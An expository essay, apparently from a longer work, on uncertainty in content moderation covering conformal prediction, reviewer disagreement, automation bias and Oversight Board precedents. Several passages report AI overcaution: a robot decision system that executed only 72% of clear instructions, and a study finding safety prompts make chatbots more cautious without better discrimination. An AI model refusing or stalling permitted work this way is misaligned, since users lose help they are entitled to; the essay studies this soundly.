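Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, kept the contested cases in a set of 142,658 online comments, each with the share of human raters who had called it toxic. The study tested an inexpensive commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text.

Yadav first tested whether low model confidence could identify the quarter of comments on which raters disagreed most. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, confidence scored 0.46. The model gave one sarcastic comment a toxicity score of 0.96, although only 30% of raters had called it toxic. Yadav then asked the model six narrower questions about each comment, such as whether it was a threat, an insult or obscene, and averaged its uncertainty across them. This measure scored 0.75.

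The second test compared how much money each signal saved when a miss cost 5, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.5. The model's own confidence saved the most, and the six questions did about as well as choosing comments at random. The earlier cost calculation explains why. If half of raters call a comment toxic, removing it has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as a review, so a review saves nothing. Review is most useful when leaving a comment up and removing it cost about the same, which happens when the chance that it is toxic is near one in six. Because the model was overconfident, only about 24% of raters called a comment toxic when its raw score was 0.5, and that happened to be close to one in six.

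A platform that wants to save money should therefore send different comments to review than one that wants people to judge contested speech. This supports the earlier conclusion that a cost-based review band is not a collection of vague cases.

Yadav's remedy generalizes less well than the finding. On hate-speech data from another platform, the six questions scored 0.52, barely above chance. Some specialist classifiers didn't need the questions because their confidence tracked disagreement among raters, but the best of these classifiers had been trained on the same collection of comments. Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of a vague policy, since some raters may have misread a comment or missed a joke.

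### When the system can ask

Request ambiguity should be the easiest kind of doubt to separate, because the system can respond by asking a question. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a decision rule for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. An instruction can be clear, ambiguous, impossible for the robot to carry out, or unsafe. For example, "Put a bolt in tray 1" is ambiguous if the workshop has three types of bolt. The robot can execute the instruction, ask about it or refuse, and each combination of instruction type and response has a loss.

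| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers reflect a preference that the robot's operator can change. Executing an unsafe instruction is the worst outcome. Asking about one still carries a penalty of 2, because a person who insists might persuade the robot to go ahead.

The system estimates the probability of each condition and, as in Chow's rule, picks the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose two instructions each have a 30% chance of being clear. The first has a 70% chance of being ambiguous, so executing has an expected loss of 3.5, refusing 3.3 and asking 0.3, and the robot asks. The second has a 70% chance of being dangerous, so executing has an expected loss of 14, refusing 1.2 and asking 1.7, and the robot refuses. A system that used only the 0.3 score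 for "clear" would treat both instructions the same way.

The thresholds follow from the same formulas as Yao's. When the only alternative to "clear" is "ambiguous", the robot executes the instruction if the chance that it is clear exceeds five in six, and otherwise asks. When the only alternative is "unsafe", the robot executes if that chance is above about 95%, refuses if it is below 40%, and asks in between.

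Good probabilities are hard to get. Derner asked a language model to classify each instruction ten times, but all ten answers agreed in 74% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and its settings. For two of the six model set-ups, a rule that used only these votes never executed a clear instruction. The final system also uses graded scores from the model for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, and combines them with the votes using a formula fitted on 432 labelled household instructions.

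The system's average loss on new household instructions was 0.28, compared with 0.83 when Derner just asked the model to execute, ask or refuse, and 0.57 when the prompt also listed the losses. The system executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. But it needed eleven model calls per decision instead of one, and it executed only 72% of the clear household instructions straight away, compared with 92% for the simple prompt. In two new settings, a production cell and a delivery robot, the prompt that listed the losses was not significantly worse than the system in four of the six set-ups.

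Derner also works out that a question is worth asking when the loss from asking it plus the expected loss after the reply is lower than the expected loss of the best action without it. A question about bolts usually meets this condition because the person wants the right bolt and has no reason to lie, but a question about the firework may not, because a chatbot can't verify the answer. Derner's tests avoided this problem by using scripted replies that made every ambiguous instruction clear.

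Researchers are testing whether chatbots can ask similar questions instead of refusing. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes instructions for a model to ask one question when the missing information could change whether it should answer, refuse or redirect the user, but not when the request is already clearly safe or clearly harmful. The paper's general finding, stated in its title, suggests that an instruction may make a chatbot more cautious overall without making it much better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

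None of Derner's four conditions is a vague rule. The robots' rules cover things like speed and payload, which a designer can state as numbers. If a rule instead banned "dangerous tools" and somebody asked for a bread knife, the robot would have to ask whoever wrote the rule, because asking the person what they meant by their request would not help.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

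All of these studies try to infer the source of the doubt from a model's output. A more direct approach is to remove one source at a time and see which cases become clear.

In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) have come closest to doing this for rules. The two Reddit employees used a language model to check each of 37,286 moderation decisions from the forum r/AskReddit against three versions of the forum's rules. They also used the model to assess whether the same rules could support the opposite decision.

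| Rules shown to the model | Opposite decision also possible |
|---|---|
| Headings only | 18.2% |
| Headings with short descriptions | 8.8% |
| Full text with examples and exceptions | 7.4% |

The posts and decisions were the same each time, so the extra rule text caused the drop. For removals, the share fell from 32% to about 10%. Ordinary confidence would have done little to find these cases, because in the same paper it stayed between 0.95 and 0.99 whether or not the moderation model agreed with human moderators.

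However, the full rules already existed, and the forum's moderators could read them. The experiment therefore shows the effect of giving a model more of a rule, which differs slightly from making a vague rule precise. The measure also depends on one model's labels. That model marked the opposite decision as possible for almost 90% of the decisions it labelled indefensible, so the figures probably include plain mistakes as well as vague cases.

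A fuller experiment would start with a few thousand posts from a real review band. Researchers would score them under all eight combinations of three changes (extra training data, extra context and a more precise rule) and record which posts leave the band each time. The three running examples should behave differently.

| Case | More training data | More context | More precise rule |
|---|---|---|---|
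| Emoji insult | Leaves | Stays | Stays |
| Firework question | Stays | Leaves if the context is reliable | Stays |
| "Bot" | Stays | Stays | Leaves |

All eight combinations are needed because some cases have more than one source of doubt. For example, a request that might give "serious uplift" to a weapon-maker could stay in the review band until the system has both the user's purpose and a definition of "serious".

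The researchers would have to recalibrate the scores for each combination and keep the thresholds fixed. Otherwise posts could enter or leave the band just because the model had become more or less overconfident, as in Hu's results.

If the extra training labels include reviewers' past decisions on "bot", the comment could leave the review band even though the rule is still as vague as before. The new examples should therefore come only from cases where people who know the rule agree.

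Rewording the rule could change the scores even if the new wording were no more precise. *CoPE* (2025), which describes a small model for applying written policies, offers a useful control. Its developers have a language model reword a policy without changing its meaning, label the same content under both versions and examine where the labels differ. Posts that leave the review band after such a rewording shouldn't count as evidence that the policy was vague.

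The strongest test would score a case under two precise versions of the rule, one that counts "bot" as a character claim and one that doesn't. If the case is vague, its score should rise under the first version and fall under the second. The score would shift this way for almost any word that a rule named, so people who know the original rule would first have to accept both versions as reasonable readings of it. The emoji insult would fail that check, because every reasonable reading of a ban on hateful comparisons covers it.

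Posts on which models disagree may provide suitable cases. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave two models the same written policy from the social network Bluesky. When the models disagreed about a post, they often cited different parts of the policy. Two of its authors judged which model had better support in the policy, and they preferred one model's citations in 51% of the disagreements. This near-even split could mean that many of the posts had two defensible readings, or that each model was wrong in about half of them. Scoring the same posts under two opposite versions of the rule would help distinguish these explanations.

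## What it means when a conformal prediction set contains both labels

Some classifiers return a set of labels instead of a score. For a comment, the set could contain "safe", "harmful", both or neither. A comment that gets both labels is not necessarily borderline. The usual way to build such sets is conformal prediction, a method from the late 1990s. It is appealing because it guarantees that the set will contain the true label at a rate the designer chooses, such as 90%.

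### Building the sets

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. It has four steps:

1. Set aside some labelled posts that the classifier did not see in training.
2. For each of these posts, measure how badly the true label fits, as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to that label. A harmful post with a score of 0.9 has a misfit of 0.1.
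3. Sort the misfits from smallest to largest. With n posts, multiply n + 1 by the target rate and round up. The misfit in that position is the cutoff.
4. For a new post, keep every label whose misfit is no larger than the cutoff.

Suppose nine held-out posts have misfits of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. (A real system would use several hundred posts.) For a target of 80%, the cutoff is the eighth-smallest misfit, 0.70, because 10 × 0.8 = 8. If a new comment scores 0.6, "harmful" has a misfit of 0.4 and "safe" a misfit of 0.6. Both are below the cutoff, so the set contains both labels. If the comment scores 0.9, the misfits are 0.1 and 0.9, and the set contains only "harmful".

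The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that the nine held-out posts and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) uses this assumption in a ranking argument. If all ten posts are ranked from smallest to largest by the misfit of their true labels, with no ties, the new post is equally likely to take any position, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the first eight. In that case, at most seven held-out posts have smaller misfits, so the new post's misfit is no larger than the eighth-smallest held-out misfit, 0.70, and its true label is in the set. In general, a cutoff at the kth-smallest of n held-out misfits gives a k/(n + 1) chance of including the true label, which is at least the target because k was rounded up.

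The argument does not depend on how good the classifier is, so *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the guarantee for any predictive model. A bad model only makes the sets less useful. As *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out, a system could meet any target by always returning every label.

Exchangeability is harder to achieve in content moderation. The held-out posts have to resemble a random sample of the posts the system will process. Posts labelled in the review queue don't, because the software selected them for review. Last year's posts may not either, because they may contain little of this year's slang.

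### From both labels to none

The same nine posts give a different cutoff for each target.

| Target | Cutoff | Scores that get both labels | Scores that get no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | None | Between 0.25 and 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.40 | None | Between 0.40 and 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.70 | None |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.90 | None |

The 80% row is the band that Chow's rule gives when an abstention counts 0.3 times as much as an error. Any error target implies such a weight, and moving from 80% to 90% lowers it from 0.3 to 0.1.

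In the 70% row, the cutoff is 0.40. A comment with a score of 0.5 has a misfit of 0.5 for each label, which is above the cutoff, so its prediction set is empty, although the same comment gets both labels at the 80% target. Chow's rule has no equivalent of this empty set.

The classifier's own accuracy explains this. Its preferred label was right for seven of the nine held-out posts, or 78%, which are the ones with misfits below 0.5. Preferred labels alone therefore fall short of an 80% target, so the method adds a second label to the doubtful posts. With a 70% target, they are more than enough, so the method can drop some, starting with the posts where even the preferred label fits poorly. If a platform improved its classifier and kept the same target, its doubtful posts could therefore go from two labels to none.

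With two classes and probabilities that add up to 1, no single setting can give some posts both labels and others neither. Sadinle and colleagues prove this using the minimum probability each label needs to enter the set. The two minimums must add up to at most 1 for any post to get both labels, and to more than 1 for any post to get neither. With three classes, empty sets and sets with several labels can occur under the same setting. In a simulated example, the region of empty sets shrank and then vanished as the permitted error rate fell from 20% to 5%, while a region of multiple labels appeared and grew. Some of the items with empty sets at 20% were almost equally likely to belong to two or three classes.

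*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) follows a common interpretation in which a two-label set indicates ambiguity and an empty set indicates novelty, meaning that the item is unlike the training data. This interpretation is awkward here because it makes the comment with a score of 0.5 ambiguous at 80% confidence and novel at 70%, although the comment itself has not changed.

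The interpretation makes more sense with a different measure of misfit. In one of their experiments, the misfit of a label is the distance from the item to the nearest example with that label. A post in an unfamiliar language might be far from all the safe and harmful examples and get neither label, while a post close to examples of both kinds would get both. A single probability can't distinguish these cases, because a low probability for one label means a high one for the other. But even with distances, a strict enough target gives every post both labels, and a loose enough one gives most posts none.

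The designer has other ways to change the number of two-label sets. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) changes how misfit is defined to produce more sets with exactly one label. Angelopoulos and Bates include a version of conformal prediction that never returns an empty set.

A two-label set means only that neither label fits badly enough to rule out, given this classifier, measure of misfit and error rate. The labels needn't be equally likely, since at a 90% target a post with a score of 0.12 gets both. The set also doesn't show why the classifier was unsure. The emoji insult, the firework question and "bot" all scored 0.5, so they get identical sets.

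Nor does a 90% target mean that one-label sets are right 90% of the time. Suppose that 40 of every 100 posts get both labels and the rest get one. The 40 sets with both labels can't be wrong, so the 10 permitted errors all fall among the other 60, for an error rate of about 17%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give the general formula:

error rate of one-label sets = (permitted error rate − share of empty sets) / share of one-label sets

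Empty sets always count as errors, so their share is first subtracted from the overall error rate. An operator can then estimate the error rate among single-label sets by counting sets, without checking any labels, although a small held-out sample calls for a correction. In one test on chemical data, no setting gave more than about 40% of the items a single label, so a system that acted only on those items would have had to escalate at least 60%.

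### Rare harmful posts

The guarantee holds on average over all posts. If 50 of 1,000 posts are harmful, then under a 90% target, 100 prediction sets can omit the true label, including those for all 50 harmful posts.

Sadinle and colleagues illustrate how average coverage can hide poor coverage of a rare class. In their example, two bell curves overlap and 95% of items belong to one class. With a 90% coverage target, this works out at about 94% coverage for the common class and 9% for the rare one. Averaging can also hide poor coverage for a group of users, such as speakers of a dialect.

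Sadinle and colleagues cite a proof that, for continuous data and with no assumptions about its distribution, only a system that always returns every label can meet the guarantee for each individual post. A guarantee for each class is possible, though. To get one, the designer calculates one cutoff from the safe held-out posts and another from the harmful ones, then tests each possible label for a new post against that label's cutoff.

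Suppose the cutoffs are 0.2 for "safe" and 0.95 for "harmful". The set includes "safe" for scores up to 0.2 and "harmful" for scores of 0.05 (1 − 0.95) or more, so posts scoring between 0.05 and 0.2 get both labels. A post scoring 0.5 gets only "harmful". The range with both labels is much like the review band used when one kind of error is worse than the other, which is another reason not to assume that two labels mean the evidence is evenly balanced.

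The change can make a large difference. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) compared the two versions on 15 datasets with a rare class, including card fraud, hospital readmissions and faults in truck air systems. It used seven kinds of classifier and a target of 90%.

| Version | Rare items whose set contains the true label | Items without exactly one label |
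|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for all items | 30.5% | 12.5% |
| One cutoff per class | 92.2% | 38.3% |

For the truck faults, which make up 1.7% of that dataset, coverage with some classifiers rose from 0.8% to 89.8%, but the number of items that need a reviewer or some other fallback tripled. The class-by-class version also requires enough held-out examples of the rare class. With a 90% target, it can't rule out "harmful" for any post until the held-out data includes at least nine harmful posts, and with a 99% target the minimum is 99. If one post in a hundred is harmful, collecting 99 would take a random sample of about 9,900 posts.

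### When the experts dispute the label

All of this assumes that each held-out post has one true label. For a contested comment like "bot", a platform would typically get that label from a majority vote, so the calibration data wouldn't record that the annotators disagreed.

*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues, 2023) examines what goes wrong when the held-out labels come from a majority vote. Suppose every held-out post is like "bot", reviewers split 60 to 40 in favour of removal, and the classifier correctly gives each post a score of 0.6. The vote labels every post harmful, so every misfit, and therefore the cutoff, is 0.4. New posts like these get a set containing only "harmful". The sets always match the voted label, but they include the decisions of only 60% of reviewers, despite a target of 90%.

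Their remedy is to draw several labels for each held-out post at random, in proportion to the experts' opinions. Ten draws per post give roughly six "harmful" labels, each with a misfit of 0.4, and four "safe" labels, each with a misfit of 0.6. The 90% cutoff becomes 0.6, so new posts get both labels.

Their main test used 1,949 cases of skin disease with 419 possible conditions. Several dermatologists ranked the conditions they found plausible for each case, and the researchers converted the rankings into weights. The target was 73%, but sets calibrated to the top-weighted condition contained only 62% of the expert weight on average. Drawing ten labels per case closed the gap but increased the average set size from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. The smaller sets could miss conditions that dermatologists had listed, including melanoma.

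Ten copies of one held-out case are not exchangeable with a single new case, so Stutz and colleagues can guarantee only that the error rate is at most double the chosen one. For the skin cases, this guarantees at least 46% coverage instead of 73%, though measured coverage was close to 73%. Splitting the held-out data again restores nearly the full guarantee. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes another approach, replacing the rankings in the usual proof with a different measure of evidence.

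Sets calibrated in this way come closer to representing vagueness. A post can now get both labels because competent judges disagree, even when the classifier has estimated their disagreement perfectly. Stutz and colleagues say such disagreement is often "irresolvable", meaning that more opinions would probably not reduce it. The guarantee also makes sense for the label "bot", because it concerns how often the set will include a randomly chosen reviewer's decision, without assuming that one decision was correct.

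The sets still depend on the target and on the other posts. Suppose that 95% of posts are clear and the classifier labels them all correctly and with certainty, while the other 5% are like "bot". Of the labels drawn for calibration, 95% have a misfit of 0, 3% have 0.4 and 2% have 0.6. With a large held-out sample, the comment "bot" gets the following sets.

| Target | Cutoff | Labels for "bot" |
|---|---|---|
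| 90% | 0 | None |
| 97% | 0.4 | "Harmful" |
| 99% | 0.6 | Both |

Each row uses the same rule, reviewers and classifier, and the classifier is as good as it could be. At 90%, the clear posts are enough to meet the guarantee, so the method doesn't have to cover the contested ones.

Expert disagreement also doesn't always come from vagueness. The dermatologists disagreed partly because the tests that would identify a patient's condition are invasive and expensive. Such a patient is at most a relative borderline case, since further testing would settle the question. The method draws labels in the same way whether the experts lack a test result or the rule doesn't settle the case, so a platform that wanted to find its vague rules would still have to ask reviewers why they disagreed.

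### Acting on one label and escalating the rest

Several recent systems act automatically when the set has one label and pass other cases to a person. For a choice between "safe" and "harmful" with a single cutoff of 0.5 or more, this rule is equivalent to a plain confidence cutoff, so it can't perform better than one. With a cutoff of 0.7, for example, the set contains both labels exactly when the classifier's confidence in its top label is 0.7 or less. Conformal prediction provides a principled way to choose the cutoff.

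Singh and colleagues nevertheless report lower costs for their system than for a confidence cutoff. In their tests a miss cost 10 and a false alarm 1, but the confidence cutoff ignored that difference when selecting items to escalate. A fairer comparison would be with the band from the cost calculation, which runs from 0.05 to 0.5 when a review costs 0.5.

The size of the saving is also unclear. The paper's summary table lists an average cost of 0.021 per item for the final system, which sent 71.9% of items to reviewers. That figure seems to exclude the reviews, which at 0.5 each would alone cost 0.36 per item. Elsewhere the paper gives a total of 0.313 at that price, 39% less than the 0.510 for a single cost-based threshold with no reviews. But the summary table lists the single threshold at 0.340, which would reduce the saving to 8%.

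With more than two possible answers, a prediction set can contain information that a single confidence figure lacks. *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that responds to multiple-choice questions with one answer, a set of answers, or no answer. Two error rates determine the cutoffs between these outcomes. The system learns those rates by trial and error, with a reward for accuracy and penalties for large sets and abstentions.

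At a 90% target, the method's average coverage was between about 92% and 94% for the six main models. For Yi-34B, the chance that a correct answer ranked above a wrong one rose from 71% with a standard conformal method to 80%. The coverage figures are generous because abstentions count as successes when the model would have been wrong. The training procedure also adjusts the error rates using results on a test set. If the published results come from the same questions, they will look better than results on new ones.

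*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison with plain cutoffs. Three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) spent four rounds debating questions with up to ten possible answers. Each model gave a probability for every answer, and the system built a conformal set from the averages. The system acted on the answer if the set contained only one, escalated the question if it contained two or more, and treated an empty set as an anomaly that needed full manual review.

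Of 4,158 test questions from eight subjects, 586 ended with all three models agreeing on a wrong answer. A system that acted whenever the models agreed would have got all 586 wrong. The researchers counted how many of these each method would have escalated at the end of the debate, and how many of the 3,434 questions with a correct unanimous answer it would have escalated needlessly.

| Method | Wrong unanimous answers escalated | Correct unanimous answers escalated |
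|---|---|---|
| Conformal set, 95% target | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Top probability below 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| Top probability below a tuned cutoff | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| Spread of probabilities (entropy) above a tuned cutoff | 80.0% | 35.1% |

The fixed cutoff of 0.95 would have performed only slightly differently from the conformal sets, letting through about 15 more wrong answers and sparing reviewers about 175 correct ones. Which is better depends on how much a review costs. Wang and colleagues accept that simple cutoffs perform comparably, but favor conformal sets for their coverage guarantee and the list of plausible answers they give reviewers. The guarantee applies only to a round chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover a system that stops the debate as soon as one answer remains.

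The averages combine very different results across subjects. In law, the conformal sets would have escalated 97.5% of the wrong unanimous answers but also 95.9% of the correct ones, so they hardly distinguished the two. In mathematics, they would have escalated only 11.4% of the wrong ones. Mathematics, where the models did best, also shows that an accurate system can produce empty sets. When the researchers relaxed the target to 90%, the average set in mathematics contained fewer than one answer in every round, so some sets must have been empty. The system would have sent those questions to manual review as anomalies.

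The prediction sets were also least helpful where reviewers would have needed them most. In law, they contained about seven of the ten options on average at the 95% target. A set with both labels is even less useful to a moderator choosing between "safe" and "harmful", because it rules out neither.

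## Whether human reviewers settle the cases sent to them

A reviewer can correct the software's mistake or, where the rule leaves the case open, make a ruling. Both happen in real review queues, and it is hard to tell from a decision alone which the reviewer has done.

### How often reviewers agree

If a share q of reviewers would remove a certain post, two reviewers picked at random will agree about it with probability q² + (1 − q)². If 98% would remove it, they agree 96% of the time. If 60% would, they agree 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. A platform could give two reviewers the same escalated posts and the same random sample of ordinary posts, then compare how often they agree on each. If agreement is nearly as high on the escalated posts, most of those posts were hard for the classifier but not for reviewers.

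The public evidence is less direct, because it comes mainly from people labelling research datasets. For example, annotators agreed only moderately about ToxiGen, a dataset made up mostly of statements whose hostility is implied. Low agreement can have causes other than a vague rule. Kath and colleagues describe research on the sentence "Sorry, I cannot do it for you", which can sound neutral or abusive depending on the speaker's tone. Two reviewers with only a transcript might disagree about it, and a recording would settle the disagreement. Kath and colleagues also describe a study in which people with a strong tendency to put themselves down labelled significantly more messages as harmful. This difference comes from the readers, so a recording or a longer rulebook might not remove it.

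Adding reviewers helps more with some of these cases than others. If each reviewer has a 90% chance of being right about a clear case, a majority vote of three is right 97% of the time. If reviewers split 60 to 40 in favour of removing "bot", a vote of three removes it 65% of the time, and a vote of 101 removes it about 98% of the time. The larger panel is much more consistent, which has some value to users, but the 98% only reflects that more reviewers favour one reading.

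### What the machine's verdict does to the reviewer

These sums assume that reviewers judge independently, which they may not do if they can see the software's suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from about 82% to 46%.

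Moderators might be more or less suggestible than radiologists, but deferring to the software would be especially harmful in a review band, because that is where the software is most often wrong. In the earlier example of 100 comments, 20 went to review, and the classifier's preferred label was right for 12 of them. Reviewers who were right 90% of the time would make two errors. Reviewers who followed suggestions as the least experienced radiologists did would make about nine, so the platform would pay for review and get about one more error than the classifier would have made alone.

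A platform can hide the score until the reviewer has recorded an answer, but it is harder to hide that the post is in the queue, and from that the reviewer can infer that something looked suspicious. Newer tools may make the problem worse. Kath and colleagues describe language models that summarise long comment threads for reviewers and draft explanations for decisions. A reviewer can ignore a score of 0.6 fairly easily, but a summary determines which parts of the thread the reviewer reads.

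### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green drew a stronger conclusion from research of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. The evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies require, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Green argues that the policies therefore do harm, because an official can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who supposedly checks it, and that person can end up with the blame. Green proposes requiring agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit that justification to democratic review.

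Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price give a partial answer in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), where they argue that people in automated systems do more than correct errors. A person may also be there to give reasons, take responsibility, or treat someone with the respect that a serious decision deserves. A reviewer who is no more accurate than the software could still be worth having for those purposes, though a company would have to say which one the reviewer was serving. The European Union's AI Act takes a more practical approach, requiring oversight of high-risk systems to be designed so that the people involved stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output. I doubt that would satisfy Green, since people can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it.

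Green wrote about governments, but the same worry applies to platforms. In March 2026 Meta said that people would keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. By July, Constantin (2026) was reporting in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users could often appeal a wrongful ban only to more AI. If so, the promise of human review was reassuring users whose appeals no person would see. Aswad and colleagues, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, take a position close to Green's remedy. They want independent oversight whether people or AI do the moderating, and regular audits of how the systems perform.

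### People against models

Much of this matters less if people are accurate enough. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six language models on "brand safety", the task of finding videos that certain advertisers don't want their adverts next to. The videos covered the same three subjects as Bachar and colleagues' tests: drugs and alcohol, war and injury, and content for children. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a video featured alcohol, and any yes put the video in the category.

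The reviewers beat every model, with an F1 score of 0.98 compared with 0.91 for the best models, two versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. F1 combines the share of flagged videos that were flagged correctly with the share of relevant videos that were found. The ranking is out of date because these models are now well behind the best available, but the kinds of error are still instructive.

| Reviewer | Misses | False alarms | Cost of errors | Cost of the work | Total |
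|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25 | 16 | $532 | $974 | $1,506 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 154 | $628 | $56 | $684 |
| GPT-4o | 140 | 44 | $2,888 | $419 | $3,307 |

The costs of the work come from the paper. The error counts are estimated from its published rates, and the cost of errors uses the earlier prices of $20 for a miss and $2 for a false alarm. At those prices, Gemini has the lowest total cost of the three, although it raised nearly ten times as many false alarms as the people did. If either kind of error cost $20, the people would have the lowest total cost by a wide margin. Knowing which reviewer is more accurate therefore isn't enough to decide who should do the reviewing, even when everyone agrees on the answers.

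The human score in the paper comes from a senior team member's check of a sample of the reviewers' decisions, so the senior member's judgement counts as the right answer. For one video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, all six models chose the death and injury category. The first reviewer didn't, but the senior reviewer agreed that it applied. The score therefore counts the first reviewer's decision as an error, though it may have been either a slip by someone who didn't recognise the character or a sensible view that a category covering military conflict is about real deaths.

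Other disagreements were plainly the models' fault. Two of them classed a video called "grass dealer", about a lawn care company, as drug content. All six did the same with a Japanese video about caffeine addiction. (Whether caffeine is a drug is a nice question, but presumably not one that a tobacco advertiser's policy leaves open.)

### What counts as a mistake

Meta reported the opposite result to the Guardian in November 2026, saying that its automated system made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. The Decoder had published the same two figures months earlier, when it covered the Financial Times's June story. Meta either repeated an old result or ran new tests that produced the same figures.

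The two companies' results don't contradict each other, since their models, content and rules all differ. But neither percentage means much until we know who decided what counted as a mistake. Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 posts. 900 are clear, and 100 are like "bot", on which reviewers split 60 to 40 in favour of removal. The reviewers get 18 of the clear posts (2%) wrong. A model gets 50 of the clear posts wrong, but it always removes "bot" because it has learned from past decisions that reviewers usually do.

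| Definition of a mistake | Reviewers' mistakes | Model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| The decision differs from the majority's | 58 | 50 |
| No reasonable reading of the rule supports the decision | 18 | 50 |

The model makes 14% fewer mistakes than people by the first definition, which is about the improvement Meta reports, but nearly three times as many by the second. Under the first definition, it also counts as finding 100 violations among the vague posts, where the reviewers found only 60. I made these numbers up, and Meta's systems may be better at the clear cases too. But Meta trains its models on reviewers' past decisions, so it should be able to say how much of the improvement comes from posts its reviewers disagreed about.

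The second definition requires somebody to decide which readings are reasonable. It also ignores the inconsistency of 60 users losing their "bot" comments while 40 keep theirs. A platform could separately report how often it treats similar cases differently, and the model would have a real advantage on that measure.

### Reasons instead of accuracy

The legal scholar Tao Huang thinks accuracy is the wrong goal for such cases. In *Content Moderation by LLM: From Accuracy to Legitimacy* (2024), Huang argues that a platform should be accurate, fast and open about what it did in easy cases. People will keep disagreeing about hard cases whatever the platform does, so in those it should justify its decision and let the user take part. Levi and colleagues cite this as a proposal to use language models to justify decisions, whereas most research measures only how often the models are right.

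For "bot", this would mean telling the protester how the company had interpreted "negative character claim" and why, and letting them reply that they had meant a paid commenter. The decision might not change, but losing an argument about a rule is easier to accept than an unexplained removal.

I find this persuasive about what users are owed, with two reservations. First, the platform has to know which cases are hard before it can treat them differently, and confidence scores are a poor guide to that. Second, a language model can write equally fluent justifications for removing "bot" and for keeping it. A reason constrains a platform only if the platform has to follow the same reason next time, which is roughly what lawyers mean by precedent.

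### How the Oversight Board turns a case into a rule

The Oversight Board is the closest thing Meta has to a source of precedent. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a post and, where it can, apply it to identical posts in the same context. The Board's broader recommendations are advisory, but Meta must respond to them.

In July 2024 the Oversight Board decided two cases together, both about AI-made nude images of women. One image resembled an Indian public figure and the other an American one. Meta had removed the American image but left the Indian one up until the Board took the case. A user had reported the Indian image, but no reviewer looked at it within 48 hours, so the system closed the report. The system also closed the user's appeal automatically, so the case had been escalated twice before any person considered it.

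Meta had added the American image to the database it uses to block copies, but not the Indian one. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had relied on media reports about the American image, and there were none about the Indian one. The Board objected that most victims of such images aren't famous, so a test based on news coverage would leave them to find and report every copy themselves.

The rule Meta had applied banned "derogatory sexualized photoshop". The Board found that both images broke the rule, but recommended replacing "derogatory" with "non-consensual" and "photoshop" with a broader term for manipulated media. It also recommended that Meta treat AI generation or manipulation of an intimate image as a sign that the person hadn't consented.

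Each change affects the middle category differently. Two reviewers with all the facts could disagree about whether a flattering nude is derogatory, because that is partly a matter of opinion. Consent is a matter of fact, so under the new word, cases are unclear because information is missing rather than because the term is vague. That alone could make the reviewer's job harder, because the reviewer usually can't ask the woman whether she consented. The last change supplies a default for when nobody knows. A reviewer who can see that an image is AI-generated now has a reason to remove it without further inquiry. This will occasionally be a mistake because the person did agree to the image, but the Board evidently thought that risk acceptable.

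A precedent doesn't always narrow the review band. The breast cancer post that Instagram's classifier removed was an easy case under the rules, which already allowed uncovered nipples for "educational or medical purposes". The Board's advice improved the classifier without changing what the rule meant, and the band grew because posts the system would once have removed went to reviewers instead.

### OpenAI's threshold for telling the police

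Chatbot companies can't usually hold an answer for a reviewer, but they can have people read a conversation afterwards. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this kind of review for possible violence. Software flags an account, and trained staff read the exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They may dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. If that investigation finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

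Human reviewers also have a middle category, for conversations that are bad enough for a ban but fall short of the standard for a police report. In June 2025, OpenAI's reviewers put an account from British Columbia in that category. On 10 February 2026, its owner killed eight people, including five students at a school in Tumbler Ridge, and then committed suicide.

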